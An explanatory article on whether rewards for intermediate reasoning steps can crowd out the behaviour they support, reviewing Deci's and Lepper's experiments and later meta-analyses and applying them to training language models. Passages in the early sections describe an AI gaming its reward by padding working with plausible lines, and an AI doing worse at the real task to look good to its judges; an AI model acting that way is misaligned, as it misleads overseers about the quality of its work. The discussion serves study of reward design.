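# Can Added Rewards for Intermediate Steps Crowd Out the Behaviour They Were Meant to Support?

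## What are crowding out, outcome rewards and step rewards?

In economics and psychology, crowding out happens when a reward added from outside weakens a person's existing reasons for doing something. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, trace the idea to two literatures that hardly cited each other for decades. In 1970 the social scientist Richard Titmuss argued, with little hard evidence, that paying for blood would make people less willing to give it. At about the same time, social psychologists began laboratory experiments on whether rewards reduce people's interest in a task. A question that looks similar now arises in machine learning, where engineers train AI systems with numerical rewards and often add rewards for intermediate steps to the one for the final result.

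Suppose a schoolchild or a language model is solving maths problems and at first gets a reward only for a right answer, which is called an outcome reward. The teacher or engineer then adds a small reward for each line of working that looks sound. This step reward is meant to make the solver reason more carefully and so get more answers right. Whoever gives it has to judge each step somehow. A teacher may skim the page, while an engineer may use a process reward model, which is a second model trained to score each step of the first one's work.

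### Three claims under one name

Writers use "crowding out" for three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. In the tables below, the behaviour is careful work, measured as the number of problems out of 100 that the solver works through carefully. The numbers are invented.

The mildest claim of crowding out is that the behaviour rises, but by less than the reward's direct effect. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, a survey of fifty experiments, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) define the direct effect as the one that works through costs and benefits alone. An incentive can also have an indirect effect, through the person's other motives. They call it crowding out whenever the total effect is smaller than the direct one.

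| Shortfall | Careful solutions per 100 |
|---|---|
| No step reward | 40 |
| Step reward, direct effect only | 50 |
| Step reward, actual result | 44 |

Finding the shortfall requires a separate estimate of the 50, because the rise from 40 to 44 looks like a success on its own. Economists usually get this estimate by working out what a purely self-interested person would do. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala in which 192 German students contributed to a common fund. Without a bonus, the students gave 37 units on average, while self-interest alone would have led each to give 25. With a large bonus for the top contributor, they gave 53 on average, while self-interest alone would have led them to give 50. Contributions rose, but the part that self-interest could not explain fell from 12 units to 3.

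A stronger claim is that the behaviour falls while the reward is still on offer. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this strong crowding out.

| Fall during payment | Careful solutions per 100 |
|---|---|
| No step reward | 40 |
| Step reward, direct effect only | 50 |
| Step reward, actual result | 35 |

One equation in their model covers both tables. It gives the total effect of an incentive as a multiple of its direct effect:

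Δθ/Δs = 1 + λ₀(λ_c/Δs + λ_m)

Here s is the incentive, θ is the person's marginal benefit from acting, and λ₀ is the strength of the person's other motives before any incentive. The presence of an incentive changes those motives by the proportion λ_c, and each unit of its size changes them by a further λ_m. Suppose that careful work rises one for one with θ, and that half of the solver's 40 careful solutions come from the answer reward and half from liking the work, so λ₀ is 20. The step reward adds 10 directly, and λ_m is zero. If the presence of the reward removes 30% of the liking, the ratio is 1 − 20 × 0.3/10 = 0.4, and the solver gains 4 careful solutions instead of 10. If it removes 75%, the ratio is −0.5, and the solver loses 5.

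If a solver has no liking for the work, λ₀ is zero and there is nothing to crowd out. A bigger reward can also make up for a loss caused by the mere presence of a reward. In the second table, a step reward worth 15 would bring the solver back to 40. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes find this pattern in an experiment by Heyman and Ariely on willingness to help a stranger load a sofa into a van. Compared with no payment, a small payment made people much less willing to help, and a moderate payment made them more willing.

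The last claim concerns withdrawal. After the reward stops, the behaviour ends up lower than it would have been without any reward.

| Loss after withdrawal | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers who never get the step reward | 40 | 39 | 38 |
| Solvers who get it for a while | 40 | 50 | 30 |

The 30 should be compared with 38 rather than the original 40, because interest in a task often fades anyway and a comparison with 40 would overstate the reward's harm. The reward worked well while it lasted, so a study that stopped at the middle column would have found no harm. Gneezy, Meier and Rey-Biel (2011), in *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior*, give the example of a child paid to learn to read, who may learn but enjoy reading less afterwards. Early experiments by the psychologists Edward Deci and Mark Lepper looked for this kind of loss, which is called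 the undermining effect. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, treat a two-session design, with pay in the first session and none in the second, as the standard test.

If the loss continues after the reward ends, that suggests the person's preferences have changed, not just their reading of the situation. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate the difference with their own switch from potatoes to pasta after they both moved to Italy. If they went back to potatoes after returning home, they had only adapted to Italy, but if they kept eating pasta, their tastes had changed. They add that persistence usually has other possible explanations too.

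### How a reward trains an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try things, scoring the attempts and adjusting the system towards whatever scored well. The system is called the agent, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to a language model. The model is the policy, its situation is the question plus the text it has written so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An attempt runs from the first token to the end of the answer.

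The return is the sum of the rewards still to come in an attempt:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training of language models sets γ to 1, so the return is a plain sum of the rewards. With an outcome reward alone, every term in the sum is zero except the last. A forty-line solution gets a single number, which doesn't identify the line where the reasoning went wrong.

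Step rewards fill that gap. They are a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to make a task easier to learn (one variety, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged). In its simplest form the total is

total reward = outcome reward + w × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n)

where r₁ to r_n are the rewards for the separate steps and w is the weight on them. Some experimenters use the share of steps that are correct instead of the sum. The choice matters, because a sum keeps growing as the solver writes more acceptable lines and a share does not.

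Training acts on the advantage, which is how far an attempt's total is above or below a baseline. A common method has the model attempt the same problem several times and uses the average total as the baseline. Training then makes attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely. Here are four invented attempts at one problem, with a right answer worth 1 and w set to 0.2.

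| Attempt | Answer | Sound-looking steps | Advantage, outcome reward only | Total with step rewards | Advantage with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 3 | +0.5 | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| B | right | 1 | +0.5 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| C | wrong | 6 | −0.5 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| D | wrong | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |

Attempt C has six plausible lines and a wrong answer. Training with the outcome reward alone makes such attempts rarer. With the step rewards added, training encourages C exactly as much as B, which got the answer right. If w were 0.05, C would still score below the average.

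The weight matters as much in real training runs. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a small language model on grade-school word problems, rewarding the share of correct steps and the final outcome with weights that add up to one. The model answered 53.75% of test problems correctly after training on outcomes alone and 63.73% after training on steps alone. With a weight of 0.1 on steps and 0.9 on the outcome, it answered only 49.30% correctly, less than with either reward alone. *SCRIBE* (2026) reports a different pattern for a larger model, which scored 95.8% on a set of competition problems with a step weight of 0.3 and 82.7% with a weight of 0.7. It is therefore hard to say whether step rewards help without specifying their weight.

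### Which behaviour the reward was meant to support

In studies of people, the behaviour at risk is usually obvious, such as drawing, giving blood or helping a stranger. For the maths solver, it could be getting right answers, or doing the rewarded steps correctly rather than only making them look correct. It could also be taking useful steps that earn no reward, such as checking an answer by a second method or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

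A model can reach the right answer through faulty working, so checking only final answers can miss differences between models. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared a model trained only on whether its answers were right with one trained to imitate solutions written by people. The two models got similar shares of problems wrong, 23.5% and 22.3% respectively. But when people checked the solutions that had the right answer, they found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. The raters disagreed a good deal, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

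Unrewarded steps are easier to overlook because nobody scores them. In the experiment by Palandye and colleagues, a step earned a reward only if it matched a calculation in the reference solution. A solver that reached the right answer by a different, equally valid route could earn little for its steps.

When we say that a reward crowds out an agent's behaviour, we need to specify which of the three claims we mean and which behaviour. An agent that padded its working with plausible lines would be reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. The padding might crowd out honest working without changing the number of right answers.

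### An offered reward and a training reward

The largest difference between the schoolchild and the language model is how the reward reaches them. The child knows that the teacher has offered a reward, and can look forward to it, resent it, or wonder why the teacher thought it necessary. A training reward is a number used to calculate changes to the model's policy, and those changes happen whether or not anything in the model represents the reward.

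Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, develops this point with an agent that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a person presses a reward button. Pressing the button strengthens whatever processing led to the rubbish going in the bin, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The agent need not think about the button, and Turner argues that it will not come to value the button above all else just because the button trained it.

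An offer of money can change what a child does before the child is paid, whereas a training reward has an effect only after an attempt has earned it. If all the attempts at a problem earn the same total, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from those scores, however large the total. A child notices when the payments stop, but a model that has finished training does not change when its engineers switch the reward off. To find out whether an agent loses a behaviour after its step rewards are withdrawn, the engineers have to keep training it with the outcome reward alone and compare it with a copy that never had step rewards.

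The contrast is less sharp for language models than for Turner's rubbish collector. Turner limits the argument to one family of training methods and says that starting from a pretrained language model changes things in ways the essay does not analyse. Such a model has already processed a lot of text about rewards, including rewards for AI systems, so some of the processing that training strengthens could well refer to reward. A user can also offer the model payment in a prompt, which is closer to what the teacher does and does not change the policy's parameters.

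The difference matters for overjustification, the theory that people see they were rewarded and conclude that they acted for the reward. A model can't draw that conclusion from a training reward unless it somehow represents the reward. Some work on training from human feedback uses "overjustification" differently. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, the researcher Scott Emmons explains to Filan that the term there means an AI doing worse at the real task in order to make its behaviour look good to the people judging it.

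### What could count as intrinsic motivation in an agent

Crowding out also requires something for the added reward to displace. In people, this is often intrinsic motivation. Deci (1971), as quoted by Frey and Jegen, defined it as acting when "one receives no apparent reward except the activity itself". In an agent, two things could play this role.

One is a bonus for learning or novelty that engineers build into the training. Machine-learning researchers call this intrinsic motivation. Yang and colleagues describe bonuses for reaching states that the agent predicts badly and for reasoning unlike its earlier attempts. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) notes that a common way to give an agent intrinsic motivation is to add a term to its reward function. Adding a step reward to the same function does not shrink that term, so in the notation of Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, both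 λ_c and λ_m are zero by construction. A large step reward may outweigh a novelty bonus and change what the agent does, but the bonus remains at full strength after the step reward is removed.

The other candidate is the tendencies a model has from earlier training. A language model first learns to predict text, and then usually learns from examples of good answers, before any reinforcement learning begins. By then it may already tend to explain its working or check its sums, with no current reward for doing so. Training on the step reward changes the same parameters that produce these tendencies, so it can weaken the tendencies themselves. They are the closer match to a child's liking for maths, though they are motivation only in a loose sense.

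*Doing the right thing for the right reason* proposes testing people and agents by making them give up more and more to continue a behaviour and seeing how long they keep doing it. If they continue past the point where they would stop their other behaviours, that is some evidence that they are not doing it merely as a means to something else.

Palandye and colleagues found an early sign that a step reward can erode a disposition of this kind. On a sample of 45 problems, 56% of the model's solutions were logically well formed before reinforcement learning, compared with 40% after training on outcomes alone and 22% after training on steps alone, even though the model trained on steps alone got the most answers right. The sample is small, and that model also wrote much longer solutions, which gave it more chances to contradict itself. With a mixed reward that put nine tenths of the weight on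 steps, the figure was 60%, so rewarding steps does not inevitably cause this damage.

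## What did the first experiments by Deci and Lepper show?

Edward Deci and Mark Lepper both tested for the undermining effect, the loss of motivation that appears after a reward stops. The leading theories of the time did not predict this effect. Behaviourists, who explained behaviour by its rewards and punishments, expected a reward to make an activity more frequent and the activity to return to its old level when the reward stopped. Theories of work motivation assumed that pay simply added to interest. As Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico explain in *Beyond Reinforcement*, Deci predicted that the activity would drop below its old level.

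### Deci's puzzles, headlines and praise

Deci (1971), in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, reported two laboratory experiments and one field experiment. In each, one group got a reward only in the second of three periods, and a control group never got one. The samples were small, with 24 undergraduates in each laboratory experiment and 8 in the field experiment.

In the experiment with money, students worked on Soma puzzles, in which the player fits three-dimensional pieces together to match a drawing. They came for three sessions on different days. At the second session, Deci offered 12 of them $1 for each puzzle they solved and did not mention payment to the other 12. At the third, the paid students heard that the budget had been enough to pay them for only one session.

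Partway through a session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on the pretext of fetching more materials. The students could carry on with the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever else they liked, while an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. This time is called the free-choice measure, and most later experiments on intrinsic motivation use some version of it. Deci took it as a sign of interest because the students had no reward to earn, had other things to do and believed they were alone.

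Lavorata's *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (2013) reports that between the first and last sessions, puzzle time in the paid group fell by 77.6 seconds relative to the unpaid group, about a sixth of the eight minutes. The result was only marginally significant, falling just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

The field experiment took place at a college newspaper, where two teams of four students wrote headlines on different days. After four ordinary weeks, Deci paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks, then told them the money had run out. Both teams thought the experimenter, who was secretly timing them, was a supervisor. After the payments stopped, the team that was never paid kept getting faster, while the team that had lost its pay hardly improved and tended to miss more work. Deci read faster writing as a sign of greater interest, which is debatable, since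 someone who enjoys writing headlines might spend longer on them. With only two teams, any other difference between them could also account for the result.

In the remaining laboratory experiment, Deci used praise instead of money. Students who solved a puzzle were told that they had done very well and that many others had not solved it. Students who failed were told that the puzzle was hard and that they had been making good progress. Over the three sessions, the control group lost interest in the puzzles, while the praised group did not. Deci wrote that praise "tended to increase" motivation, but the increase was relative to the control group's decline.

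Richard Ryan and Deci developed self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that grew out of these experiments. Even so, Ryan and colleagues judge that all three experiments had too few participants and that a leading journal would very likely reject the paper today. They add that the groups in the laboratory experiments differed in interest before any reward was given, and that arts and technical students seemed to respond differently to praise. They think the paper mattered more for its method and ideas than for its data.

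In 1972 Deci published follow-up experiments with a simpler design. Each student came once, worked under one reward scheme and had a free-choice period straight afterwards. Paying students to solve puzzles again reduced the time they then chose to spend on them. Paying them just for turning up did not, which suggested that contingency, or what the reward depends on, makes a difference. Praise raised interest among men but not women, which Deci had not predicted.

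### Lepper's drawing experiment

In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973), Lepper, Greene and Nisbett studied children aged about three and a half to five and a half at a nursery school on the Stanford University campus. They put attractive drawing materials in the classrooms during free play, recorded how much each child used them, and randomly assigned the children who showed an interest to three groups.

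Each child went to a separate room to draw. Children in the expected-award group first agreed to draw to win a "Good Player" certificate. Children in the unexpected-award group got the same certificate but did not hear about it until they had finished. The remaining children neither expected nor got an award.

Two weeks later the drawing materials went back into the classrooms, and observers again recorded how much the children used them. According to Lavorata, the children who had drawn for a certificate spent 8.59% of their free time drawing, compared with 16.73% for the children with no award. The children who had received an unexpected award drew about as much as those with no award. Greene, Sternberg and Lepper (1976) add in *Overjustification in a Token Economy* that only the children who had drawn for a certificate drew significantly less than they had before the experiment.

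Children in the unexpected-award group received the same certificate and the same adult attention, but their interest in drawing did not fall. This makes it unlikely that winning a certificate made children feel finished with drawing, or that the adult's attention made ordinary drawing seem dull. Because the unexpected-award group did not know about the certificate, they could not have drawn to get it. The loss of interest among the children who expected an award therefore seems to have come from drawing under a promise of reward, rather than from the reward itself. Lepper's team had expected this based on the theory of overjustification, while Deci put more weight on people's sense of being controlled by a reward.

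The children in the expected-award group were promised a certificate, but they also had to agree openly to draw for it, which may have made them think about why they were drawing. A reward that people expect but hardly notice may have less effect. Greene and colleagues cite experiments by Michael Ross in which expected rewards reduced children's interest only when the rewards were prominent.

### Credits for maths over several weeks

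Many schools use reward schemes that are very different from a single certificate. In a token economy, teachers give pupils tokens or credits for good behaviour over weeks or months, and the pupils exchange them for prizes or privileges. Some researchers argued that repeated rewards of this kind would not have the undermining effect. In one of their studies, five children played more with an activity after a period of rewards than before it. Greene and colleagues objected that the study had no control group, so nobody could tell how much the children would have played without the rewards.

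Their own experiment had 44 pupils aged about nine to eleven, in two classrooms of a state school where many families were poor. For an hour a day the pupils could choose among four sets of maths games, such as pegboards with rubber bands and shape puzzles. After 13 days without rewards, they could earn credits for 13 days towards the certificates and trophies that the school already gave out for maths. Three hours of play with the rewarded games earned one credit. The credits then stopped. The experimenter told the pupils that other classes thought the scheme unfair, and left the games in the classroom for 13 more days.

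In three of the groups, each pupil earned credits for only two games. In one group these were the pupil's two favourites, in another the pupil's two least favourite, and in the third two that the pupil chose. A control group earned credits for all four games, so the credits gave its members no reason to prefer one to another. The classroom staff did not know which group each pupil was in. The table shows the average minutes a day pupils spent on the two games, with the control group's time on matching games for comparison.

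| Games that earned credits | Pupils | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two the pupil picked | Credit for these two only | 14.5 | 21.9 | 6.8 |
| | Control group | 13.8 | 14.8 | 16.1 |
| Two least played | Credit for these two only | 6.7 | 22.4 | 3.5 |
| | Control group | 6.1 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| Two favourites | Credit for these two only | 19.3 | 25.6 | 14.7 |
| | Control group | 17.8 | 15.0 | 13.0 |

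The credits worked in all three groups while they were offered. After they stopped, the pupils who had picked their own games played them less than half as much as the control group did, and the pupils who had earned credits for their least-played games fell short by a similar amount. Both differences were statistically significant, but some pupils had left the school during the study, and the comparisons used only nine and eight matched pairs. Greene and colleagues also excluded one pupil in the least-played group who had ignored the credits.

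The pupils who got credits for their favourite games went from 19.3 minutes a day to 14.7. Pupils in the control group also tired of their favourites and ended at 13.0, so the drop alone doesn't show an undermining effect.

This pattern does not fit the theory well, because rewards should reduce interest most among the pupils who had the most to begin with. Yet the pupils given credits for their favourite games were the only ones who did not fall below the control group. Greene and colleagues think that the control group's own drift away from its favourites may have hidden an effect. They point to a doctoral study by R. H. Colvin of children who liked art. Some earned tokens for using their preferred materials, and others got tokens whatever they did. After four weeks the tokens stopped for everyone, and the children who had earned theirs then used the materials less than the others did.

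Pupils who picked their own games lost the most interest, even though having a choice ought to make people feel less controlled. This may be because the researchers had asked these pupils to think about their reasons and then write down which games they wanted credit for, which resembles the agreement that Lepper's team asked of the nursery children. The experiment can't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of thinking about the reward.

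Total time on all four maths games did not differ reliably between groups or between phases, so pupils who left the rewarded games mostly moved to the other two.

### A dull task and an interesting one

In *The Self-Perception of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Calder and Staw tested the role of initial interest more directly by varying it. They found Deci's experiments very difficult to interpret because of problems with the methods, and noted that earlier researchers had all used tasks that were interesting to begin with. In their experiment, 40 male undergraduates each put together 15 simple jigsaws. Half the students had jigsaws with pictures from magazines, including three *Playboy* centrefolds, and half had blank ones cut the same way. In each half, ten students saw a dollar bill at the end of the room and were told they could have it when they finished. The others were told nothing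 about money.

Paying students raised their enjoyment ratings for the blank jigsaws and lowered them for the picture jigsaws. Paid students rated the picture jigsaws below the blank ones. Calder and Staw also asked how much time the students would give to similar experiments without pay. The answers followed the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant. With ten students in each group, this is modest evidence, but it fits the idea that a reward can displace only an existing interest. It also conflicts with the token-economy result, in which interest fell in the least popular games but not in the favourites.

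### Other explanations for the drop

If people randomly assigned to receive a reward do less of an activity after losing it than people who never had it, something about the reward or its removal caused the difference. Loss of interest is only one possible cause, and the design does not show which cause was responsible. Groups as small as Deci's could also differ by chance, which is why later researchers pooled many such experiments in meta-analyses.

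Rewarded people often do more of an activity while the reward lasts, so they may have had enough of it by the end. Greene and colleagues looked for signs of this in the maths games. If pupils were growing tired of the games, those who had played most in the earlier phases should have played least afterwards. None of the 14 correlations they calculated was more negative than −0.05. This check is weaker than it sounds, because pupils who like a game tend to play it more in every phase, which could hide the effect of tiredness. Lepper's drawing experiment is less open to this objection, because the children in all three groups had the same kind of drawing session.

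Disappointment is harder to rule out. Deci's students had been earning a dollar a puzzle and then learned that the money had gone. They might have left the puzzles alone because they were annoyed, or because working for nothing now felt unfair, even if they still found the puzzles as interesting as ever. Two of the later experiments partly address this. The control group in the maths study also lost its credits, and the comparison children in Colvin's study also lost their tokens, so a general bad mood about lost rewards can't explain the differences. But only the children in the other groups had learned to connect the reward with particular games or materials, and they could have been disappointed with those specifically. The nursery children who received an unexpected certificate had never been promised a reward, so their results don't settle the matter either.

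Time spent on a task is also an imperfect measure of interest. Ryan and colleagues point out that a student on a break during an experiment may still feel some pressure to perform. Ryan, Koestner and Deci found in *Ego-involved persistence* (1991) that this kind of pressure can keep people working. Some participants were "ego-involved", meaning roughly that their self-esteem depended on doing well. When they got no feedback on their performance, they tended to keep working on the task in their free time for longer than other participants, but did not report the interest and enjoyment that should go with intrinsic motivation. They may have been trying to prove to themselves that they could do it.

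For this reason, a study that measures free time and asks people how they feel is more convincing than one that only measures free time. Calder and Staw cite a 1971 experiment by Arie Kruglanski and colleagues, in which rewarded children rated the task as less enjoyable and were less willing to volunteer for similar ones. In the maths study, by contrast, the final questionnaire showed no differences between the groups, even though the pupils had changed which games they played.

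## Do the meta-analyses agree that rewards undermine motivation?

In their meta-analyses, psychologists on both sides of a long dispute have found that people who expect a prize or payment just for doing an interesting task later spend less of their free time on it. They disagree about the effect of rewards for doing a task well, and about how much the first effect matters outside the laboratory.

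A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Experimenters measure interest in seconds, minutes or points on a rating scale, so the results first have to go onto a common scale. Most of the meta-analyses in this dispute use Cohen's d:

d = (average of the rewarded group − average of the unrewarded group) / standard deviation within the groups

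The standard deviation measures how much people in the same group differ from one another. Suppose unrewarded students spend an average of 240 seconds of a free period on a puzzle, rewarded students spend 200, and the standard deviation is 100 seconds. Then d is −0.4. A negative d means the rewarded group showed less interest, which is the undermining effect. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. With a d of −0.4, about a third of the rewarded students would still spend longer on the puzzle than the average unrewarded student.

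### Cameron and Pierce find little harm

The early meta-analyses supported the undermining effect. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, describe one from 1988 in which Rummel and Feinberg found lower motivation in 83 of 88 comparisons. However, Rummel and Feinberg had deliberately chosen rewards that seemed likely to make people feel controlled. In 1994 Cameron and Pierce pooled about 100 experiments of all kinds but found only one small negative effect, which they thought was easy to avoid.

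Cameron and Pierce averaged over every kind of reward and found no reliable change in free-choice time and a small rise in self-reported interest (d = 0.14). Praise raised both measures by almost 0.4 standard deviations. Tangible rewards, such as money, prizes and certificates, lowered free-choice time (d = -0.21) but did not reliably change self-reports. They concluded that teachers had no reason to avoid reward schemes. They also wanted psychologists to abandon Deci and Ryan's cognitive evaluation theory, which holds that a reward reduces interest when it makes people feel controlled and increases it when it makes them feel competent.

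In *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic rewards* (1996), Lepper, Keavney and Drake accused Cameron and Pierce of consistently misusing the methods of meta-analysis. Cameron and Pierce replied that protests did not change their results. Deci, Koestner and Ryan recall in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001) that the pair also insisted any meaningful criticism would have to include a new analysis of the data. Also in 1996, Eisenberger and Cameron regrouped the 1994 data in *Detrimental Effects of Reward* and argued that rewards do harm only under narrow conditions.

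### Deci's group pools 128 experiments

Deci and colleagues then did the new analysis, using 128 experiments that had an unrewarded control group and a task that was at least moderately interesting. Some came from unpublished doctoral dissertations. Of the 128 experiments, 101 measured free choice and 84 asked people how interesting or enjoyable the task was. All measured interest after the reward had ended. The table gives the average d for each kind of reward, and "unclear" means that the 95% confidence interval included zero.

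| Reward | Example | Free choice | Self-reported interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangible, for something other than the task (task-noncontingent) | $2 for attending the experiment | −0.14 (unclear) | +0.21 (unclear) |
| Tangible, for working on the task (engagement-contingent) | Sweets for drawing some pictures | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Tangible, for finishing it (completion-contingent) | $1 for each puzzle solved | −0.36 | −0.17 |
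| Tangible, for doing it well (performance-contingent) | A reward for beating 80% of participants | −0.28 | −0.01 (unclear) |
| Tangible and unexpected | A certificate announced afterwards | +0.01 (unclear) | +0.05 (unclear) |
| Positive feedback | Hearing that one has done well | +0.33 | +0.31 |

The self-report average for completion-contingent rewards depends heavily on two outlying experiments. Deci and colleagues reported −0.17 without them, but the average was −0.03 with them included. Removing one outlier from the free-choice experiments, which was one of Deci's own, strengthened that average from −0.36 to −0.44.

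Engagement-contingent rewards lowered free-choice time more among children (d = −0.43) than among college students (d = −0.21). Praise raised it among students (d = 0.43) but had no clear effect on children. In the few experiments that varied the wording of praise, simply telling people how well they had done raised interest (d = 0.66), while praise that pressured them, for instance by adding that they had done as they should, lowered it (d = −0.44).

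Behaviourists had suggested that the undermining effect was temporary, like feeling full after a meal. Deci and colleagues found no sign of this in experiments with children, where the effect size was −0.40 immediately after the reward ended and −0.53 more than a week later. Almost no studies had measured adults after a similar delay.

The largest drop in free-choice time in the analysis (d = −0.88, six experiments) came from performance-contingent rewards where some or all participants got less than the maximum. The control groups in these experiments got no feedback on their performance, while rewarded participants could tell from a small reward that they had done less well than they might have. In three other experiments, both groups were told they had done badly, and the reward then made almost no difference (d = −0.03). Three experiments are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest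 that much of the drop came from the negative feedback rather than the reward itself.

### Which choices drive the disagreement

Deci and colleagues attributed part of the difference between their results and Cameron and Pierce's to how each analysis handled dull tasks. Deci and colleagues excluded these tasks from their main analysis, whereas Cameron and Pierce had pooled them with interesting ones. Pooling could hide an effect that occurs only with interesting tasks.

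| Tasks | Number of experiments | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 10 | −0.40 |
| Dull | 10 | +0.30 |
| All | 20 | −0.05 |

Pooling the two kinds of task makes rewards appear to do almost nothing, although they have a noticeable effect on each. The real data have a similar pattern. In 11 experiments that included both kinds of task, tangible rewards changed free-choice time by −0.68 for interesting tasks and +0.18 for dull ones, though the increase was not statistically reliable.

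Even so, pooling dull tasks with interesting ones explains little of the dispute, because few experiments used dull tasks. When Deci and colleagues added the dull tasks back, the average free-choice effect of all rewards moved only from −0.24 to −0.21. Cameron and Pierce's comparable figure was −0.06, so pooling accounts for about a sixth of the gap between the two analyses.

Decisions about individual experiments account for more of the disagreement. Deci and colleagues classed the dollar in Calder and Staw's jigsaw experiment as a reward for completing a task, but Cameron and Pierce had classed it as a reward for taking part. In another experiment, students could win up to $2 depending on how quickly they put puzzles together correctly. Cameron and Pierce classed this as a reward for completion, and Deci's group classed it as a reward for performance. Reclassifying an experiment changes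 the averages of two categories, and some categories were small. For completion-contingent rewards, Eisenberger and Cameron had only 8 free-choice experiments and found no clear effect (d = −0.12), while Deci's group had 19 after removing the outlier.

The choice of control group can matter as much. One experiment with young children had several unrewarded groups. In one of them, the adult avoided eye contact and ignored the children's attempts to interact, and these children then showed much less interest in the activity than any other group. Cameron and Pierce compared the rewarded children with this group, which made the reward look less harmful. Deci and his colleagues used the comparison that the original researchers had recommended. They also reported that Cameron and Pierce had listed one effect as 2.80 when it should have been 0.22.

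Cameron and Pierce dropped about 20% of the results as outliers, compared with about 4% in the later analysis. Dropping extreme results can remove mistakes, but also real differences between situations. Deci and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people earned money for guessing coin flips and others for building models. Payment greatly increased interest in guessing coin flips (d = 3.09), perhaps because money is a normal part of gambling, but reduced interest in building models (d = −0.87). Averaging the two effects gives 1.10, which hides the loss of interest in building models.

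These corrections come from one side of the dispute, and some are matters of judgement. Two people on Deci's team, one of them a co-author, classified the experiments independently and mostly agreed. Their agreement makes careless sorting less likely, but it doesn't show that the categories were right.

### The argument moves to rewards for doing well

Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron replied in 1999 that the category of performance-contingent rewards was too broad. They argued that a reward for meeting a specific, demanding standard makes a task seem important, while a reward for vague or minimal performance makes it seem trivial. Grouping the two together could hide a benefit.

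Deci and colleagues had tested an earlier version of this claim. In the six experiments they examined, people earned a reward for beating a specific standard, such as outperforming most other participants, while the control group got the same positive feedback without a reward. Free-choice time was lower in the rewarded groups (d = −0.21), but the confidence interval ran from −0.44 to 0.03. The results don't support a benefit, and they are also compatible with no effect.

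In *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) accepted the point about dull tasks and analysed high-interest and low-interest tasks separately. Rewards increased free-choice time on low-interest tasks. On high-interest tasks, praise increased motivation, but tangible rewards reduced it if people expected them and they were only loosely tied to performance. When rewards depended on how well people did, motivation was either higher than in an unrewarded group or no different. Cameron and colleagues still concluded that rewards are not generally harmful.

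This result narrowed the dispute considerably, although neither side presented it that way. Cameron's group now reported an undermining effect in the situation Lepper had studied, where children draw for a certificate they get however well they draw. In *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) answered another paper by Cameron from the same year. They wrote that Cameron's paper had found no problems with their work, and that the new meta-analysis it described seemed to repeat the old errors.

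### What people do and what they say

Nearly all the evidence for undermining comes from the free-choice measure. In the 1999 data, expected tangible rewards lowered free-choice time by 0.36 standard deviations and self-reported interest by only 0.07. The correlation between the two measures was fairly weak, averaging 0.35 in 17 experiments that reported it. It should be strong if both measure the same thing well.

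Part of the difference is an artefact. When an experimenter had reported too little to calculate an effect, Deci and colleagues entered it as zero. They did this for 26 of 121 self-report effects but only 8 of 150 free-choice effects, which pulled the self-report averages closer to zero. But this can't account for all of a fivefold difference.

People may also misjudge their own interest, or politely tell an experimenter that they enjoyed the task. Free-choice time would then be the better measure, although disappointment at losing the pay could shorten it too. The results for performance-contingent rewards are the hardest to interpret, because these rewards lowered free-choice time by 0.28 but didn't change self-reports. The averages don't show whether people lost interest without noticing or admitting it, or still liked the task and stopped for some other reason.

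### An update with 142 experiments

Lehtivuori's doctoral thesis, *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?* (2023), is the most recent large synthesis of the laboratory evidence and covers 142 randomised experiments. Lehtivuori used much the same categories as Deci's group but included only published work. The table compares the thesis's free-choice results with those of Deci and colleagues (1999) and Eisenberger and Cameron (1996).

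| Reward | 1996 | 1999 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | +0.38 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Unexpected, tangible | no clear effect | +0.01 (unclear) | −0.04 (unclear) |
| Expected, tangible, all kinds | −0.25 | −0.36 | −0.41 |
| For working on the task | −0.29 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| For finishing it | −0.12 (unclear) | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| For doing it well | −0.13 (unclear) | −0.28 | −0.24 |

The 2023 results are close to the 1999 results but do not independently confirm them, because the two analyses share many experiments. For example, all the experiments on unexpected rewards in Lehtivuori's analysis date from 1985 or earlier.

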